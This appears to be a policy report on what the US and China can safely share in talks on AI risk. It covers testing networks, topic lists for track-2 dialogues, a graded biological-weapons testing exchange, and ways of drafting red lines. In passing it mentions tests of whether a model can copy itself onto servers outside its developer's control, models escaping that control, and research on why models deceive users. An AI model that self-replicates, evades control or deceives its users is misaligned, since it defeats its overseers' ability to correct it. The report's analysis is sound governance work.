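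The network also seems to do less testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the paper found no later one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that the American withdrawal from joint testing has left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal".

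That April 2026 verdict now looks a little harsh. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance on good testing practice, and it still lists the United States as a member. The network's visible output has shifted from joint tests of models to published advice on how to test them.

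Chinese testers can also read that advice, which includes general guidance on elicitation but covers only existing automated tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that it leaves out how to build new tests, how to attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. These methods matter most for weapons risks.

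The members had not settled Thurnherr's question among themselves either. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question.

### Lists drawn up for talks with China

In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, Guest and Williams (2024) started with China, the harder case for sharing information. They asked what American and Chinese experts could discuss in unofficial talks, known as track 2, without leaking anything sensitive.

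They wanted to avoid two harms. "Proliferation" spreads knowledge of how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals how strong a country's AI already is when its government would rather keep that secret. The second harm doesn't clearly fit the four-risk test, because a rival can learn how good American cyber defences are without getting better at AI. The rival might then invest in other kinds of attack, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

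Guest and Williams consider these subjects low-risk as long as nobody brings in private technical details or private knowledge of what a country's systems can do:

- developers' practices, such as risk assessment before release and outside audits
- lessons from each country's regulation
- which risks need international agreements or institutions, and what behavioural limits to set
- ways to keep dangerous AI out of third parties' hands, such as norms for publishing research
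- how a catastrophic accident or misuse could happen
- the rules and standards for safety evaluations

They would also allow some technical work, such as anomaly detection and multi-agent safety. Anomaly detection flags strange behavior in an AI system and does little to improve the system's performance. Multi-agent safety, which keeps AI systems from causing harm when they interact, seems less clear-cut, because a method that stops AI agents from interfering with each other could also help a developer get more work out of a team of them.

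For evaluations, they separate a model's offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, such as copying itself onto a server its developer doesn't control. They would share technical details only for tests of evasive abilities. A rival has little obvious use for a model that nobody, including the rival, can control. They admit the separation is imperfect, because methods for testing whether a model can replicate itself may also help people build better agents.

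RAND is more cautious about technical subjects and suggests keeping to risk management frameworks, thresholds at which a dangerous ability should cause more concern, and lessons from running a safety institute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance have each published a risk management framework, so both countries have something to contribute.

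In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries agree, rather than subjects on which cooperation is safe. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries' positions overlapped on each subject, and settled disagreements by discussion.

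| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, input controls, liability, pilots and testbeds |

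The American evidence in the study is dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from executive branch documents, and the study relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect continuity in areas such as standards-setting, but their grades describe positions as of 2024. They also caution that talks would not necessarily be most valuable in areas of common ground.

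Their grades can even conflict with the other lists. Thurnherr and RAND both treat risk management as a safe subject, while Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on risk assessments. Both judgments can be right, because two governments that assess risk differently may have more to learn from talking than two that already agree, and they can explain their differences without revealing anything about a model.

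The lists agree most closely on evaluation standards and on lessons from existing rules and institutions. Thurnherr and RAND also list incidents, which would also fit under Guest and Williams's lessons from regulation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers belong to a small circle. Oliver Guest commented on drafts of both Thurnherr's paper and the study of dialogue topics. Saad Siddiqui, the study's lead author, had contributed ideas to Guest's brief.

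A Chinese list is therefore a useful check. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes work on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, incident reporting and risk classification. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, published the list in September, after Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks.

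The proposals diverge on technical testing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want testing protocols and red-teaming to be central to the exchange, and their short list of risks includes cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Guest and Williams would exclude technical details of those same tests from the discussions.

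### An exchange on biological weapons tests

Suppose the two governments consider an exchange on how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Xiao calls biological misuse a logical place to start, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries' concerns about such weapons overlap fairly strongly. Officials can divide the proposal into parts and grade each one, rather than accept or reject the whole subject.

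| Part | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Open | It describes events and requires no knowledge of a particular model |
| Duty to report | Open | It concerns law and procedure, which are mostly public |
| Who tests, and when | Open | The rule is safe to discuss, though a developer's current plans may not be |
| Standards for test design | Open in general terms | Good scientific practice is public, but details of weapons tests are sensitive |
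| Content of the tasks | Closed | The questions and answers may contain weapons knowledge |
| Elicitation methods | Closed for this subject | They draw out the dangerous ability itself |
| Results for unreleased models | Closed | They reveal capabilities and company secrets |

*Definition of an incident.* Thurnherr suggests asking how much damage an event must do to count, and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. In biology, officials also need to decide whether to count cases where a model gave someone serious help but the person never acted on it. A definition that required injuries would miss these early warnings. Officials can make that decision without describing the help itself.

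*Duty to report.* The two sides can compare who has to report, to which authority and how quickly. They can exchange blank forms freely, but a completed form might describe exactly how a user got past a model's safeguards.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents both support testing models before and after release. American documents tend to value outside testers for their independence, while a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba treats them as an option for firms that can't do the testing themselves. Officials should discuss when models should be tested and by whom, but not which tests any developer is currently running. Guest and Williams warn that if a participant reveals that a developer has begun red-teaming for a particular danger, the others may conclude that its models have become capable of it.

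*Standards for test design.* The Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What information should AI evaluators share?* in July 2026 in answer to the network's open question. It recommends that evaluators disclose their purpose, method, model settings and margin of error. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, for example, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent, so a model that gets 87 right may be no better. Testers can discuss margins of error using a harmless test. For weapons tests, the institute suggests that evaluators explain how they built and checked the question set, perhaps with artificial examples, without releasing the questions. Human uplift studies need more care, because the network's guidance doesn't cover them and officials have no agreed public text to rely on.

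*Content of the tasks.* The Canadian institute would allow evaluators to share weapons-related questions and answers in limited cases, with carefully vetted recipients who need them. It distinguishes what the public, trusted bodies and a model's developer should each receive. A rival's officials should receive only what the public does, since American officials would have no say over who saw the questions next.

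*Elicitation methods.* Of the work that stays closed, this is the most harmful to withhold. Guest and Williams argue that governments can reasonably refuse to show a rival how to bring out a model's offensive abilities, and might even prefer that the rival be unable to measure those abilities in its own models. But a Chinese developer that measures badly may publish the weights of a dangerous model without realising what it can do. Guest and Williams accept that sharing could make sense if a rival were likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to use the ability as a weapon, but they do not estimate how likely that is. Until somebody does, it is sensible to share no more than the general elicitation guidance the network has already published.

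*Results for unreleased models* fail both of Thurnherr's questions. A competitor could learn from them what the developer plans to release and which lines of research are working, and the developer would have good reason to stop cooperating with the institute that shared them. After release, officials can discuss whatever the developer or the institute has published.

The choice of subject can itself reveal information. Guest and Williams point out that if one side keeps stressing AI-designed biological weapons, the other may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the first side's models have improved in that area. That risk is smaller now that experts in both countries have publicly proposed the subject, but a sudden request to move it to the top of the agenda would still attract attention.

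### What each side could learn

China has years of experience with mandatory reporting, and its system has recently become stricter. The Cyberspace Administration of China's new measures on cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and combined duties previously spread across several laws, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. An ordinary network operator must report a "relatively significant" or more serious incident to the provincial authority within four hours of detecting it, as Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* explains. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) ranks the requirements among the strictest in the world.

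American officials can read the measures but can't learn from the text how well the deadlines work. Chinese officials may know how often a report made within four hours turns out to be wrong, or whether companies play down incidents to stay below the threshold. A government designing its own reporting rule would want to know both.

The Chinese rules also have a gap that the two sides could usefully discuss. Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* describes an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or its data and applications. If a model is working normally and gives a user dangerous advice about a pathogen, it has damaged no network, so the event might fall outside the definition, however serious it is.

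China's separate rules for generative AI might catch it as illegal content. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes a duty to stop generating such content immediately and take corrective measures such as retraining the model. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked research academy similarly put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

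Chinese testers could learn from Biden's order by also testing how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. A content check can show that a model refuses forbidden requests, but not how much help a determined user could get through a series of innocent-looking ones.

However, American officials shouldn't assume that Beijing's concern is firm. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee's draft safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but the committee removed the reference from a later draft. American officials could use an early meeting to ask why.

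### Objections to governance exchange

RAND's seatbelts-and-brakes objection, that a rival may put safer AI to more dangerous uses, is strong against sharing advice on how to certify a system as reliable enough for military use. It is much weaker against sharing incident definitions, which don't make any system more reliable by themselves. Washington also can't withhold safety guidance it has already published online, such as NIST's framework. Guest and Williams add that few developers would knowingly release a model they had found to be dangerous, so better testing should prevent some accidents. Their argument depends on the developer caring about the danger, and it works better for accidents than for weapons that a government wants.

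A second worry is that governments, not only China's, use standards to help their own companies. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the first Trump administration positioned NIST to compete with China through international standards bodies. Staying away wouldn't end that competition, and would let the other side write more of the text. Siddiqui and colleagues would limit standards talks to the safety of commercial products and leave out national security matters. MacCarthy and Schonander favour an exchange in which each government describes its practices and neither adopts anything in return for a concession. Without a joint text, each side has less opportunity to favour its own companies. But some useful work needs a joint text, including any incident system in which both governments have to mean the same thing by "incident".

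Shared safeguards could also enable censorship. Guest and Williams point out that China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so its officials may treat speech that Americans consider ordinary as misuse. A method for blocking weapons questions might block political ones just as well. This is a reason to agree on the specific misuse before discussing how to prevent it, and to avoid endorsing a general category such as "harmful content".

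The most practical objection is that detail can make a safe subject sensitive. A general account of how developers audit their models is harmless, but a full account of one audit might reveal the model's design or training data. If a laboratory suddenly tightens its precautions, that change alone may lead listeners to guess that it has built something more powerful.

Guest and Williams would keep private technical details and private knowledge of capabilities out of the discussion, whatever the subject. An official can apply that rule during a meeting more easily than a list of approved topics. But Guest and Williams concede that some conversations would be more productive if people could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems. Experts limited to published work may have little new to tell each other, and the easiest way to restart a stalled discussion is to offer a private example.

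## Writing the line: by technology, by counterpart, or by both

Whether a private example breaks a red line depends on the line's wording, often chosen years earlier with other cases in mind. Most existing rules name a technology, name a counterpart, or apply only when both are present. Governments wrote few of them with talks on AI risk in mind, but an official who has to draft a red line quickly will usually start from an existing text and copy its faults.

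### Naming the technology

In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, named ten technology areas as critical to the EU's economic security. The *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) lists four items under AI: high performance computing, cloud and edge computing, data analytics, and "computer vision, language processing, object recognition". These cover spam filters and software that fits a trend line to a shop's sales. A note describes the listed technologies as "not exhaustive", so the AI area may also include technologies that are not listed.

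The European Commission chose the areas by three criteria, which its *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) calls "narrowly defined": the technology's power to transform other sectors, the risk that civil work feeds military programmes, and the risk that someone uses the technology to violate human rights. A general-purpose technology like AI meets all three almost automatically, so the criteria can identify AI as an area but don't help anyone decide which parts of it matter.

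That would do little damage in a list meant only for study, as the Commission intended this one to be. It wrote that only a detailed risk assessment could justify any measure, and that measures should be precise in scope. Two years later it was using the same list to decide who could join research projects. The European Commission's *General Annexes* (2026) set the conditions for its research programme, Horizon Europe, in 2026 and 2027. They allow the Commission to keep Chinese-controlled organisations out of "innovation actions" (projects close to the market) in any of the ten areas.

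The Commission adopted the work programme before the assessments were finished. Agence Europe's *Horizon Europe* dates the adoption to 11 December 2025. The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026), completed that same month, reports that officials were still refining the results for AI and three other areas and preparing assessments of the remaining six. The damage is limited because the bar applies only where the conditions of a call for projects include it, so officials can leave it out of a call for better spam filters.

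EU ministers took a different approach in May 2024. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024) asks for an appraisal of each project on four factors:

- the European organisation's own weaknesses, such as dependence on foreign money
- the field of research
- the country where the partner is based or from which someone controls it
- the partner organisation itself, including its military links and its plans for the results

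The combination of technology and partner sets the level of risk, so a university could run a language-processing project with one partner and refuse the same project with another. This is a better way to judge a project than checking it against a list, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever decides. The Recommendation defines "critical knowledge and technology" to include fields that are key to competitiveness, social welfare or security, which covers most of what a technical university does. Under the Recommendation, member states should also pay attention to the outcomes of the Commission's risk assessments. But the Commission had already provided for classifying the final document, so a university may have to act on findings that its researchers can't read.

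The Recommendation is still not legally binding. In October 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, pledged to put research security into law through a European Research Area Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission announces new measures to strengthen research security* (2025). The Commission proposed the act on 2 December 2026. Its summary, *ERA ACT*, covers research freedom, data sharing, the recognition of doctorates and joint research priorities, but lists no research security measure. The EU institutions hope to agree on the act by the end of 2027, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). In the meantime, universities have guidance and some practical help. The Commission planned to pilot a platform with information about foreign research institutes at the end of 2026. INSPIRING ERA's *From policy to practice* (2026) describes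 a November 2026 event where one of the main questions was still who should assess the risks.

### China's catalogue and its secrecy law

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is much closer to a working rule. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Each entry names a technology and the specific techniques within it that the government controls. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, the commerce and science ministries added "personalised information push service technology based on data analysis" to the restricted part. They also added AI interfaces that use techniques such as speech recognition and microphone arrays.

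An engineer can tell that those words cover TikTok's recommendation algorithm. They also seem to cover the suggestions on a recipe website, because the entry sets no level of performance or scale. None of the 2020 additions mentioned large language models, which matter more now. By late 2026 the ministries had proposed more AI entries, but a catalogue of named techniques will always lag behind the field. Officials can, however, remove an entry as visibly as they add one. The revision of December 2023 cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, and another in July 2025 added techniques for making battery materials.

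The catalogue also applies to cooperation, because Chinese law counts a transfer through "economic and technical cooperation" as an export. An exporter of restricted technology needs preliminary approval before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign party. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to contribute a restricted technique to a joint safety project would need that approval before discussing terms, and American participants might mistake its silence for unwillingness.

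China's law on guarding state secrets, revised in February 2024 and in force since 1 May 2024, draws lines by information rather than by technology. A state secret must concern national security or interests, and officials must designate it through a set procedure, giving it a level of secrecy and normally a maximum term. The limits are 30 years for top secrets, 20 for the middle level and 10 for the lowest. Agencies must review their secrets every year.

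The 2024 revision added a looser category, "work secrets", for matters that an agency produces or obtains in its work that aren't state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects" if released. The law does not define these effects or set classification levels or time limits for work secrets, and it leaves their management to separate rules. Almost any unpublished fact about a regulator's performance could qualify, because embarrassment could count as an adverse effect.

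This matters for exchanges that ought to be easiest. Chinese officials who know how often companies' four-hour incident reports turn out to be wrong learned it at work, so they have good reason to treat it as a work secret unless a superior has cleared it in advance. American negotiators should therefore send detailed questions early, because an official who has to answer on the spot will probably give only the published text of the regulation.

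### Naming the counterpart

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American items. For many of them, the requirement covers every item subject to American export rules, including goods that other buyers could get without a licence. Officials may add an organisation if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

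A committee drawn from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Each published entry gives the organisation's name and usually its address, the items that need a licence, and how officials will treat an application.

The main advantage of a list like this is that exporters can check it in seconds. They don't need to understand machine learning to see that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has been on it since January 2025. But a list of names goes out of date faster than a list of technologies. A listed company can work through a new subsidiary, which officials then have to find and list separately. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed companies, but in November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

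The Entity List is also a narrow red line for cooperation. It controls what goes to a listed organisation but not what comes from it, so American testers could download and examine GLM-5.2. Published information generally falls outside the export rules, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with a colleague at a listed institute.

People who aren't sure of this tend to stay away altogether. After the Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, American companies could not tell whether their engineers were allowed to share technical information in standards meetings that Huawei attended. Some held back, while Huawei's engineers kept attending. The listing was meant to keep American technology from Huawei, but it also reduced American influence over international standards. These exchanges should have stayed open from the start, but the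 department did not issue a rule permitting them with Huawei until 2020, and did not extend it to other listed organisations until 2022.

A government can also exclude a class of counterparts by describing it rather than naming each member. Horizon Europe excludes every Chinese university that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology administers or supervises, because of the country's policy of fusing civil and military research. If the ministry takes over another university, the rule covers it without an amendment. The drawback is that these universities can't take part in any project under the work programme, including one on soil or biodiversity.

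### Requiring both

Canada's rule for university research applies only when the subject and the counterpart are both a concern. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) sets out two lists, one of sensitive research areas and one of research organisations with links to military or state security bodies. Since May 2024, the federal granting councils have refused to fund a project that would advance a listed area if any of its researchers has a current tie to a listed organisation.

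| | No current tie to a named organisation | Current tie to a named organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Project uses a listed technology | Eligible | Eligible |
| Project advances a listed technology | Eligible | Not eligible |

Three of the four combinations of technology and counterpart are still allowed. The department also strongly encourages research in sensitive areas with like-minded partners, which a rule based on technology alone would make harder.

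Where the line falls depends largely on whether a project uses a technology or advances it. A project advances a technology if it aims to produce knowledge that contributes to the technology's development. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a social scientist who sorts data with AI, which counts only as use. If the scientist improves the AI along the way, the project counts as advancing the technology and the scientist has to report it. The person who has to notice this change will usually be the researcher, who has the least to gain from doing so.

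Canada also settled in advance several questions that vague rules leave open. A person has a tie to a listed organisation if they are employed or hold an appointment there, conduct research there, or receive funding or in-kind support from it. Past ties don't count, so a student who has left a listed university can join a project. Co-writing a paper with someone from a listed organisation does not create a tie, but including that person in work under a grant for sensitive research may break the policy. Large international consortia sometimes require papers to list hundreds or thousands of co-authors, and the government allows people from listed organisations to be among them if they had no direct part in the funded work.

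Applicants with a named role sign a statement that they comply, and officials check random samples of funded grants twice a year. The department promises to publish the results each year.

The policy still has gaps. It covers federal grants to universities, so a company or a privately funded laboratory can do the same work with the same partner. A researcher can resign from a listed institute shortly before applying and stay in touch with colleagues there. The government admits that organisations missing from its list may also be risky, and asks researchers to do their own checks.

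It can also be too wide. The list includes machine learning and makes no exception for safety research. A study of why models deceive their users would probably count as advancing machine learning, just as an attempt to make a model more capable would. The government tells researchers who aren't sure to lean towards caution, which widens the line a little each time someone follows the advice. If one project under a grant advances a listed technology, the applicant has to declare the whole grant.

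The Canadian government calls its policy country-agnostic, meaning it targets risks wherever they come from. The organisations on its list are in China, Iran and Russia, according to Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships*. The neutrality has a practical effect, even if critics could fairly call it a formality. A researcher at an unlisted Chinese university remains eligible, but would not be under a rule that named China.

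The Canadian form is probably the best of these models for cooperation between universities. It works less well for talks between governments. A list of organisations can separate a civilian university from a military one, but when the partner is the Chinese state, whatever one ministry learns can reach the others. The official then has to rely mostly on the description of the information.

### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

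Canada lists what it won't fund and leaves everything else open. Horizon Europe, by contrast, makes Chinese organisations ineligible for its main type of research project "unless otherwise stated". The Commission then lists the parts of the programme in which they may take part, including climate science, biodiversity, food systems, cultural heritage, and research on democracy and governance. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* confirms that the conditions of an individual call can open other parts to them. Organisations established in China cannot take part in innovation actions at all.

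A forbidden list leaves a dangerous new technique open until an official adds it, while an allowed list keeps a harmless new subject closed until an official adds it. Officials have less reason to hurry when adding to an allowed list, because a project that never started produces no scandal. For example, the open parts of Horizon Europe do not include health research, so a European team that wants to work with a Chinese institute on an infectious disease needs a call that specifically permits it or an individual exception, even if the work has no military use.

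An allowed list is useful because nobody has to imagine every way a partner could do harm. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members permitted only the sensors they had certified. Tests of biological weapons knowledge should also use an allowed list, because nobody can write a complete list of dangerous questions and writing one would itself be dangerous.

The choice between an allowed list and a forbidden list should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An allowed list is safer for copies of weights, test questions and access to secure computers, where a single error can be permanent. A forbidden list is better for subjects of conversation, because officials can stop a discussion that is heading somewhere sensitive and there are too many useful subjects to approve one by one. A government can use both in the same dialogue, with a short list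 of forbidden information and a short list of documents that participants may hand over.

### A number or a judgement

Officials also have to choose between a measurable threshold and a standard such as "sensitive". The EU's AI Act contains both. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate that number before paying for the training. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users and the quality of the training data.

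A threshold treats everyone alike and lets people plan, but it measures something other than the harm, such as computing power. A small model trained on a larger one's answers may use little computing power and still be good at attacking networks. A huge model trained only to forecast the weather would exceed the threshold and threaten nobody. People can also design a product to fall just below the threshold, and the right number changes as technology improves, as American officials found with chips.

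A standard can follow the harm more closely because whoever applies it can look at the whole case. But two officials will reach different answers, and an anxious one will refuse. The word "sensitive" on its own gives a junior official no guidance, and China's "certain adverse effects" gives little more. Canada's "advance" is also a standard, but it is usable because it comes with a definition, examples and an office to ask.

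The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has criteria for deciding when a specification is good enough to be worth having. A dual-use item belongs on its list if it is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The members also evaluate:

- whether the item is available from countries outside the group
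- whether they can control its export effectively
- whether they can write a "clear and objective specification" of it
- whether another international regime already controls it

Most AI items do poorly on this test. The weights of a leading unreleased model could pass, because only the developer has them, the developer can guard them, and officials can name the file in the specification. General knowledge of how to train such a model fails, because much of it is public and an engineer can carry the rest across a border in their head. Elicitation methods for cyberattacks fall in between. A non-public method may give a real advantage, and officials can describe the class of methods fairly well, but someone could share the method in one sentence of an email. An incident definition fails the first requirement, since nobody builds a military capability out of one.

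Wassenaar's influence on practice has weakened. China is not a member, and the arrangement is not a treaty, so each member decides whether to license a given export. Changes to the list need consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked many since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States imposed its controls on AI chips without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree, and in 2025 the EU added items to its own dual-use list that Wassenaar had not adopted. But the agreed list still forms the core of American and European export controls, and its criteria are still in use. A 2018 American law on emerging technologies, for example, requires officials to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would actually limit its spread. Of the criteria, drafters of red lines most often neglect the requirement for a clear specification,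 though it is easy to apply.

### Classify it or leave it open

In September 1985, President Ronald Reagan addressed the problem of vague categories in university research by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies had to use classification. They had to decide whether to classify before they awarded a grant, and could place no other restriction on conducting or reporting unclassified research unless a statute provided for one.

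The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

This rule is attractive because it forces a decision. An authorised official must identify the information to be classified and take responsibility for classifying it. Classification also costs money, because people need clearances and secure rooms, whereas a label such as "sensitive but unclassified" costs almost nothing to apply. A government that has to pay for each restriction will impose fewer of them.

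NSDD-189 remains in effect. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it after the attacks of September 2001, and the export rules still exclude the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. But the government now controls university research mainly through rules on the people who take part in it. Since 2021 federal policy has required researchers to disclose foreign positions and support, and in 2022 Congress barred participants in certain foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. In October 2026 the Pentagon said that all 30 universities it had audited had cut ties with foreign entities of concern. These rules do not classify any research, but a professor who is free to publish every result may still lose a grant over a co-author.

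The directive leaves a larger gap for AI, because the most valuable knowledge about advanced models is in private companies that don't intend to publish it, and the directive never covered proprietary research. In most cases the government can't classify that knowledge either, because it may classify information only if it owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A training method that a company invented with its own money normally meets none of those conditions. "Classify it or leave it open" is still a good rule for what officials themselves know, such as the weak points of the electricity grid. For company secrets that a government has seen during testing, the red line has to take the place of classification, so its wording has to be almost as exact.

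### Redrafting a vague line

Suppose an American official receives this instruction before a meeting with Chinese counterparts:

> No cooperation on frontier AI with military relevance.

The instruction is unclear in every part, though it sounds firm. "Cooperation" might mean only joint research, or it might include a phone call about an accident. "Frontier" describes a different set of models every few months. "Military relevance" could apply to any general-purpose model, since armies also translate documents and write software. An official who took the instruction literally could not report that a leading American model had escaped its developer's control, yet a generous reading would allow a joint cyberattack test with a model just behind the frontier.

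**The item.** Whoever wrote the instruction presumably had a particular loss in mind, so the official should ask what it was. If the answer is American tests of offensive cyber ability, the item is the non-public tasks, solutions and simulated networks in those tests, and the non-public methods for drawing out a model's best performance. The word "frontier" can be dropped, because a test is just as useful to a rival whichever model it was built for. "Military relevance" can be dropped too, because criminals also attack networks.

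The line also has to specify the activity and the recipient. Copying a test and describing its contents both reveal it, so the line should cover any disclosure. An allowed list of recipients makes sense because nobody can take back a test once it has been disclosed. The government can name the partner institutes that may receive the material instead of keeping a register of every Chinese organisation that may not.

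Stating the harm gives the official a way to settle cases the drafters did not foresee. Here, the harm is that a recipient could train or direct a model to attack networks more effectively, which a set of worked solutions allows but a published score does not.

Like the Entity List, the rule can require specific facts before an official refuses to share material. The most important, taken from Wassenaar's question about foreign availability, is why the recipient can't already get the material elsewhere. The official should record that and how the material would add to an attacker's abilities; a page is enough. If the only reason anyone can write down is that the subject is cyberattacks, the red line doesn't cover the material.

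One official should make the decision and be accountable for needless refusals as well as leaks. An intelligence agency would mostly hear about the leaks. The director of CAISI, the American testing centre, is a better choice because the centre needs both developers' trust and a working relationship with foreign testers. The director can consult the National Security Agency, which knows more about attacks on networks. A deadline would prevent the director from refusing by not answering. If the director misses it, the decision should go to the Commerce Secretary.

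The Huawei case is a good reason to write down which subjects stay open to cooperation, even when they seem obvious. The list should be a set of examples. Otherwise, a nervous reader will treat it as complete and assume that anything not on it is off limits.

A review of the line after six months is reasonable because open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only months. By then, a rival's own models may have made some of the protected material worthless. Whether the line should lapse if nobody reviews it is a separate choice.

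Put together, the instruction might read:

> Until the review on 1 June 2027, officials and government-funded institutes may not disclose non-public tasks, solutions or simulated networks from tests of offensive cyber ability, or non-public methods for eliciting that ability, except to the partner institutes in the annex. This is to prevent a recipient from training or directing a model to attack networks more effectively. In case of doubt, the director of CAISI decides within ten working days, after consulting the National Security Agency, and records specific facts showing that the recipient lacks the material and that it would add to this risk. If the director does not decide in time, the Secretary of Commerce does. This rule leaves everything else about cyber testing open, including incident definitions, reporting duties, when developers should test, published methods and results, and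 urgent warnings of an attack or a stolen model.

This version is more than 130 words, far longer than the original, but an official can apply it during a meeting. If a Chinese tester asks how many steps of UK AISI's simulated attack a released model completed, the American can answer from the published results, but has to decline to say which prompt got the model past the step where it had been stuck unless the method is public.

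Other requests remain hard to decide. A Chinese laboratory might ask for the simulated network to test a model before publishing the weights, and the rule would not allow it. A government that thinks an accident is more likely than misuse can add the laboratory to the annex, and would then be making that judgement openly.

The new line doesn't cover interpretability, chips or the weights of unreleased models. Weights need a line of their own because the harm from sharing them is different, and so are the evidence and the people who can judge it. Adding "and related subjects" to this line, as some officials will want to do to close what they see as a gap, would not meet that need. The rule also binds only officials and institutes that take public money, so stopping a private company from publishing its own cyberattack test would take an export control or a contract.

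A detailed line shows a rival what the government values and may hint at where its lead is largest. The government can reduce this risk by publishing the part on what stays open and giving the description of the restricted item only to the people who have to apply it. Those people need the description because a participant who knows only that some things about cyber testing are off limits will avoid the whole subject, just as they would under a vague line.

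## How US controls on AI chips grew, shrank and grew again

Officials can rewrite a red line however carefully their predecessors worded it. US controls on AI chips are the best documented example, because the Commerce Department publishes most changes with their thresholds and reasons, and because the Biden administration promised to keep the controls narrow. These controls restrict sales rather than talks, but a red line for talks can expand in the same way, with less of a public record.

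### What the small yard promised

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the policy as "small yard, high fence". The yard was the set of technologies the government would protect, and the fence was the trade and investment controls around it. According to Geoffrey Gertz's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (Center for a New American Security, 2024), the policy promised to restrict only a narrow set of advanced technologies with military uses and let broader trade with China continue.

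Sullivan also had a more ambitious aim, saying in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. Commerce officials cited that aim the next month when they briefed the public on new chip controls, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

These two aims are hard to reconcile. A government that wants to keep certain chips out of weapons programmes can stop adding restrictions once it has done that, but one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to restrict anything that would help its rival catch up, including things with no particular military use.

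### The first line and its first repair

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, which it would normally refuse to grant. The rule applied to chips that both had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it handles. That speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

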